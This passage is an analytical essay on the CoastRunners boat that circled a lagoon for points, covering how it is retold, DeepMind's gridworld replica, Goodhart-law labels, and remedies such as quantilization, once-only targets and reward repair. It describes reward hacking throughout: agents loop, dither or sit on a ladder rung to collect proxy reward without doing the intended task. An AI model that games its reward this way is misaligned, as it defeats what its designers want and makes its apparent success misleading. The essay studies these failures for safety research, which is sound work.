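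### Atari, and what counts as winning

CoastRunners was a browser game, but Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment. The mistake is a little surprising because they set out to verify the historical accuracy of their anecdotes. Broadview Press also calls it an Atari game, in the same sentence that correctly says OpenAI used Universe.

Whether the loop was a failure at all could depend on what the game was used for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent succeeds through a loophole. They even call such behaviour a good sign. By that standard the boat did very well. OpenAI had put CoastRunners in a benchmark, but that benchmark was meant to measure racing, which the boat did badly.

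The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, goes further in its retelling and says the player doesn't have to cross the finish line to win. If that were true, the score would be the goal and not a proxy for it, so the case would be neither misspecification nor Goodhart's law. The writer then describes the agent's strategy as not trying to win the race, and so seems to use "win" in two senses. OpenAI said only that the agent could get a high score without finishing, and the goal in the game's blurb is to reach the finish line first.

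### The barrel and the fire

The oddest changes come from Clark (2025), who retold the story in a conference speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, almost nine years after he and Amodei published it. In the speech, the boat heads for the centre of the course and drives through one "high-score barrel". It then turns hard, bounces off some walls and sets itself on fire "so it could" hit the barrel again. In the 2016 post, there are three targets in an isolated lagoon, and the boat scores well *despite* catching fire.

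Describing the fire as a means to an end presents the boat as a more purposeful agent. Clark adds that it was willing to keep burning as long as it obtained "its goal, which was the high score". This favours the adversarial reading, which needs an agent with a goal of its own, but the only goal Clark gives the boat is the proxy, so it lacks an adversary's separate goal.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a CSET policy brief by Rudner and Toner, has a milder version. Its boat loops endlessly in a harbour, "repeatedly setting itself on fire rather than finishing the race". This description omits the targets, so a reader might think the boat earned points by burning.

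Clark also says the boat is no different from a language model trained on a confusing reward that "correlates" with being helpful. If the comparison is exact, the boat's score must have correlated with racing, which is the premise the Goodhart reading is missing. Clark's account deserves some weight because he worked on the original 2016 post. But that post is better evidence, because the correlation he mentions is the language model's, he gives no data for the boat, and his other details differ from what he wrote at the time.

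*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a version of the paper on hackable rewards, makes another small change by having the boat collect "powerups". In most games a powerup makes the player faster or stronger. If the targets had done that, hitting them would have been a means of winning, and the boat would fit Marklund and colleagues' account of means treated as ends much better than it does. OpenAI reported that the targets gave points and mentioned no other effect.

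### Missing and miscoded facts

Broadview Press's retelling reports the 20 percent lead over human players but omits OpenAI's claim that the loop scores higher than any normal completion of the course. Both the threshold argument for extremal Goodhart and the argument for misspecification depend on that claim.

The case study is also unclear about whether the score ever tracked the goal. It says the score "diverged" from the goal, which suggests that the two once matched. But its lesson for students is about a proxy that fails to capture the real goal, and the score could have failed in that way from the start.

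The loop appeared in an internal training experiment, but the AI Incident Database codes its timing as "post-deployment". This suggests that OpenAI released a trained agent and then saw it fail in new conditions, which would fit the idea that the reward function was extrapolated beyond its training domain. The database also lists the AI as the main cause, but if the reward was misspecified, the main cause would be the designers' choice of reward.

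### A boat race on eight cells

In 2017, DeepMind researchers, Krakovna again among them, rebuilt the problem in a form simple enough to calculate by hand. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments, each with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden *performance function* that measures what the designers want.

In the gridworld boat race that Huang and colleagues later reused, the boat loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for entering an arrow cell clockwise. The track has eight cells around a wall, and every second cell has an arrow. The hidden performance function is the boat's clockwise movement minus its anticlockwise movement over an episode of 100 steps. Unlike CoastRunners, the gridworld has no rival boats, lagoon or finish line.

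A lap of eight steps earns 4 points, and so do eight steps back and forth over a single arrow. Over a whole episode, a boat following either plan enters an arrow 50 times and earns 150 − 100 = 50 points, but the racer completes twelve and a half laps while the other boat completes none. Leike and colleagues likewise say that the exploit earns as much reward as driving round the track.

If the boat starts just behind an arrow, both plans produce the same sequence of rewards, +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. Giving later rewards less weight therefore can't break the tie, and neither can making the episode longer. In CoastRunners, by contrast, a longer episode would have increased the loop's lead.

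By Krakovna and Kumar's criterion, the loop's win over racing in CoastRunners suggests a change in regime, while its tie with racing in the replica suggests model insufficiency. The replica is therefore a different subtype of extremal Goodhart from the original game. The threshold argument also doesn't apply to the replica, because a perfect racer gets 50 points too.

The spacing of the arrows produces the tie. On an eight-cell track with *k* arrows, a lap earns 3*k* − 8 points, and eight steps back and forth over one arrow always earn 4. (With three arrows, assume that no two are next to each other.)

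| Arrows on the track | One lap | Eight steps back and forth | What the criterion suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Change in regime |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Model insufficiency |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | Neither, since racing scores more |

Removing one arrow makes the replica more like CoastRunners, and adding one removes the advantage of cheating. It would be strange if such a small change to the track made the failure a fundamentally different kind. The causal reading depends less on the layout, because the boat earns its points by entering arrows without making progress whether there are three arrows or four.

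The tie also makes "misspecified" a slightly awkward word for the replica, although Leike and colleagues use it. If a misspecified reward must give some unwanted behaviour a higher score than the wanted one, this reward doesn't quite qualify, because a perfect lap and perfect cheating earn the same score. Perfect cheating does earn more than careless racing. A boat that goes round the track but wastes two of its 100 steps against a wall enters 49 arrows and earns 47 points.

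Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-based. That is correct, but with no discounting, a potential that depended only on the boat's position would give no net reward for either the boat's loop or a full lap, because both end where they began. To tell them apart, the state would have to record how many laps the boat has completed.

### What agents did in the replica

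Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extended version of DQN), for a million steps each. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. They reported that both algorithms earned high reward and learned to "dither instead of completing the boat race".

The reward alone can't explain this, because racing earns just as much. A likely explanation is that cheating is easier to learn. It requires the right move in only two cells, while a lap requires the right move in all eight. Once an agent has learned to cheat perfectly, it has no more reward to gain. Leike and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

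In 2026, Huang and colleagues added a little evidence from a third algorithm, PPO. Their study changed the weights of well-behaved agents until some of them cheated. They had trained those agents on true progress because, they say, an agent trained on the proxy alone "discovers the exploit by itself". They mention this only in passing, in an appendix, and don't report the number of runs. Still, it agrees with the 2017 result, and their episodes could last twice as long, up to 200 steps.

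Huang and colleagues also call the problem *underspecification*, meaning that several quite different behaviours are equally good under the reward. That describes the replica accurately, but it doesn't fit CoastRunners, where OpenAI's reward was higher for looping than for racing.

The replica is more useful than the original for checking whether the score ever tracked the goal, because anyone can work out the answer for the replica. An untrained boat that picks among its four moves at random goes clockwise a quarter of the time, goes back a quarter of the time, and bumps into a wall half the time. On average it makes no progress and ends an episode with about −62 points. But runs with more clockwise moves tend to enter more arrows, and across many such runs the correlation between points and progress is about 0.63.

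Training then breaks this relationship, since a boat that cheats perfectly gets 50 points with no progress. The replica therefore has a correlation before training, which nobody has shown for CoastRunners, and it meets Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect more clearly than the original does. It doesn't quite meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking if the random boat is the base policy, because the cheating boat makes no less progress than the random one. With a base policy that drifted even slightly clockwise, the replica would meet both of their conditions.

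None of this can be applied to the 2016 experiment, because the correlation in the replica comes from arrows spaced evenly along a track with nowhere else to go, whereas CoastRunners had a lagoon that the boat could enter.

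## Whether the label changes the remedy

One way to compare the labels is by the remedy each implies for OpenAI. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gives a remedy for each type. For extremal Goodhart, he recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads to situations drastically different from those in which the proxy was learned. For causal Goodhart, he recommends checking that the proxy really causes the goal before acting on it. If the boat's reward was simply misspecified, OpenAI needed a different reward.

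For the boat, these remedies mean limiting how strongly training optimizes the score, preventing the boat from earning points repeatedly from the lagoon targets, or rewarding it for finishing.

### Choosing from the top tenth

*Quantilization* limits optimization. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a version by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor's version starts with a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what people would be likely to do, ranks that behaviour by the proxy, and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it simply imitates ordinary behaviour. As *q* shrinks, the choice approaches the highest-scoring behaviour in the distribution.

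If an act has probability *p* in ordinary behaviour, a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most *p*/*q*. So, as Taylor showed, the expected harm from a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour.

Suppose the ordinary behaviour is human racing, as in the earlier example of 1,000 races, where 990 players try to finish and 10 circle the lagoon and outscore every racer.

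| *q* | Races to choose from | Chance of looping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% |

The chance of looping equals *p*/*q* in every row, which is the highest the guarantee allows. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think each smaller *q* was an improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk "until (possibly sudden) failure".

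If none of the 1,000 players had circled, quantilization would prevent the loop at any value of *q*, whether or not score tracked winning among those players. But the top tenth by score would race better than average only if score did track winning.

If the ordinary behaviour is random steering and one random run in a million completes the course, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would finish at most one race in 100,000, because the limit of *p*/*q* applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Most of the time it would pick a run in which the boat hit a few targets by chance. A much smaller *q* would leave only the highest-scoring random runs, but nobody knows whether random key presses produce a complete race more often than a long, well-timed loop.

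Progress under random steering can be calculated for DeepMind's gridworld replica. In the top 1 percent of runs by points, the boat advances about 12 cells on average, or a lap and a half. In the extremely rare runs that earn the maximum of 50 points, it averages 50 cells, because each of the 50 arrows it enters moves it one cell clockwise and in between it is as likely to go forward as back. Quantilizing over random steering would thus produce some racing in a game where trained agents learned to move back and forth. That works only because racing and cheating earn the same number of points in the replica.

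### Quantilization on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) opens with the boat race and tests a form of quantilization. It separates the reward an agent observes from the true reward. In its diagram of the boat race, the two rewards match on most routes and differ in the loop, where the true reward is zero. The diagram relies on OpenAI's assumption that the score reflected racing everywhere else.

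Their test world was a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The quantilizer explored at random, picked one of the tiles whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. The table compares the quantilizer at a threshold of 0.5 with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that seeks the highest observed reward. The figures are average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps each.

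| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer | Even draw among goal and corrupt tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.133 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.621 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.666 | 0.72 |

The last column is calculated as 0.9*g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* is the number of goal tiles. The quantilizer comes close to this value with two or four goal tiles but falls well short with one. Even with four, choosing uniformly at random picks the corrupt tile one time in five, and the true reward varied widely between runs. Quantilization works here to the extent that good tiles outnumber bad ones.

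Everitt and colleagues speculated that a quantilizer playing CoastRunners would need to give up only about 20 percent of its observed reward to choose from a large range of winning policies. They took OpenAI's 20 percent as the loop's lead over "a winning strategy", but OpenAI had compared the loop with the human average. (Falling from 120 points to 100 is also a loss of about 17 percent, not 20.)

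A more serious problem is that many bad policies may also clear the lower threshold. A looping boat could enter the lagoon late or occasionally miss a target and still score as well as a good racer. Everitt and colleagues recognized that sampling among high-reward policies doesn't help if most of them get their reward from the same corrupt place. Their more general quantilizer gives a policy more weight when its reward comes from more states. If that meant counting targets, a loop with 3 targets and a course with 40 would be chosen in a ratio of 3 to 40.

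They described this general version as unsuitable for practical use. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Counting each target once

The causal remedy is to count each target only once. Circling the lagoon then earns 3 points, however long it lasts. On the invented course of 40 targets, a full race earns 40 points, or 43 with a detour through the lagoon.

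This change fixes the problem under all three diagnoses. It removes the route to unlimited points that bypassed the goal. A boat must travel along the course to get more than 3 points, so the highest scores again come from following the course. A full race also scores higher than the loop.

Rewarding each target only once still doesn't express the whole goal. A boat with time to spare would take a detour for three more points, and coming first would earn no more than coming last. If the final target stood before the finish line, the boat would have no reason to finish. The agent would also need a record of the targets it had already hit, because a target that has reappeared looks the same as a new one.

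A reward for finishing, larger for earlier finishes, would be closer to what OpenAI wanted, but an untrained agent would receive it too rarely to learn from it. A reward for net progress (distance forward minus distance back) comes more often and, like other potential-based rewards, adds up to zero when the boat circles the lagoon.

A new reward can have its own loophole. If OpenAI had added a bonus for crossing the finish line and let the race continue, the boat might have gone back and forth across it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) describe a similar problem in Seaquest, a submarine game. They replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, and the agent never learned to resurface, because the extra time shooting enemies made up for the penalty.

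Marklund and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps patients practising short exercises in self-restraint and never cures them. The provider would fix that fault, but the system might then pursue another intermediate goal that needed its own fix.

Quantilization has the opposite weakness. It leaves the faulty score in place, so the loop can return as *q* shrinks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need both kinds of remedy. Weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and even a reshaped reward fails when optimized too hard.

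A time limit is another simple fix, and it isn't tied to any of the labels. On the invented course, the loop beats a full race only after 80 seconds, so OpenAI could have ended every race before then, provided that a boat could finish in time. That would have required no change to the scoring rule or the learning algorithm.

### OpenAI's three proposals

In its 2016 post, OpenAI suggested three lines of research that might prevent such failures: learning from demonstrations, human feedback, and transfer from other games.

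An agent that learned from demonstrations would copy human players, and OpenAI expected nearly all of them to try to complete the course. This is quantilization with *q* = 1, so the agent would loop about as often as people do, but it would be unlikely to race much better than they do. In Enduro, a car-racing game that Ibarz and colleagues studied, the human expert averaged 641 points. An agent that learned from comparisons between clips of play, without demonstrations, reached about 1,600, while a similar agent with demonstrations reached about 1,200. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, agents made no progress without demonstrations, because they had to explore so much before earning anything.

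OpenAI thought that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" from people might have stopped the boat from circling. That seems plausible if people judge whole races, since they would see that the boat never finishes. Ibarz and colleagues, however, used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, between clips of about 1.7 seconds. If a circuit of the lagoon takes 6 seconds, a clip would cover less than a third of it. A viewer might prefer a clip of a boat neatly hitting a target to one of a boat driving along an empty stretch of the course.

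Most of the comparisons in that study came from a program that used the game's own score. In CoastRunners, such a program would have favored the loop, so the feedback would have had to come from people. But human feedback sometimes led to unwanted behavior too. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart offered an easy hit.

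To use transfer learning, OpenAI proposed training on many similar games and inferring a "common sense" reward, which might favour finishing the race because that is usually the goal of a racing game. It warned that the inference could fail, since an agent used to small penalties for leaving the road might treat leaving it as unimportant where the stakes were higher. Another risk is that a system that learned from other racing games might have inferred that the goal was to score points, because OpenAI had already trained agents on those games' scores with apparent success.

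### The agent on the ladder

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the feedback stops. In their main experiments, a network learned a reward from the comparisons, which kept arriving while the agent trained. They then froze reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. The predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

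In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward was high there. The top rung is on the way to the key, but an agent can stay there without going on to get it, much as the boat could keep circling in the lagoon.

The same labels fit the ladder. The learned reward was misspecified, and the agent collected it without getting the key. It is also a good example of extremal Goodhart, because this reward was learned from a limited set of cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a learned reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons and still be badly wrong where optimization concentrates.

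Continuing to collect feedback during training worked as a remedy. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits only when the reward was frozen, because otherwise annotators could mark down an exploit once it appeared often enough in the agent's play. This remedy corrects the reward where optimization has exposed a fault, so it applies to more than one of the diagnoses.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed this approach for rewards that people write by hand. They give an agent looping through checkpoints in a racing task as an example of the problem. Their method keeps the original reward and learns a correction:

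new reward = original reward + correction.

The method compares the trained agent's runs with runs from a reference policy, which need not be very good. When the original reward ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse run.

On the invented course, deducting half a point for each lagoon hit cuts the loop's score in a 100-second episode from 50 points to 25, below the 40 for a full race. But a boat that can finish the course in 60 seconds could circle for 40 seconds first and score 10 + 40 = 50 points. Further comparisons would have to expose that plan too. The incentive to circle first disappears only when the deduction reaches a full point.

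On several reward-hacking benchmarks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that repairing the reward worked better than learning one from scratch and took substantially fewer comparisons. They simulated the human preferences, so these results don't show how well the method works with annotator mistakes like those in Pong.

### Is classifying worth the trouble?

In 2019, Krakovna and Kumar mapped safety problems onto the four types of Goodhart's law. They hoped a consistent classification would help researchers find solutions to whole classes of problems, including ones not yet encountered. Krakovna later commented that writing the post had clarified her own thinking, but that connecting such classifications now seemed less valuable to her than it once had, because few people had engaged with the post or proposed other ways to match the categories.

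A lack of comments is weak evidence about whether a classification helps anyone fix a system. A better reason to doubt that it helps is that someone who has watched the boat circle can see that the same targets shouldn't keep earning points, whatever the failure is called. A label can even mislead. Krakovna and Kumar apply the term "causal Goodhart" to tampering, so an engineer who used the label in their sense might try to protect the score counter, which was working properly.

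The categories could be more useful before training, when nobody has seen the loop. A designer worried about extremal Goodhart would ask how the boat would behave if it got the highest possible score, and one worried about causal Goodhart would look for ways to earn points without making progress. Either approach could have led OpenAI to discover the loop in the lagoon.

The choice of remedy also depends on whether score ever tracked winning. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that training agents against an adversarially chosen reward gives better worst-case performance than earlier methods. The method is meant for proxies that correlate with the goal. If higher scores went with better racing among human players, OpenAI could reasonably have kept the score and either repaired it or used a method like this. Otherwise, it would have done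 better to discard the score and base the reward on finishing times and places.
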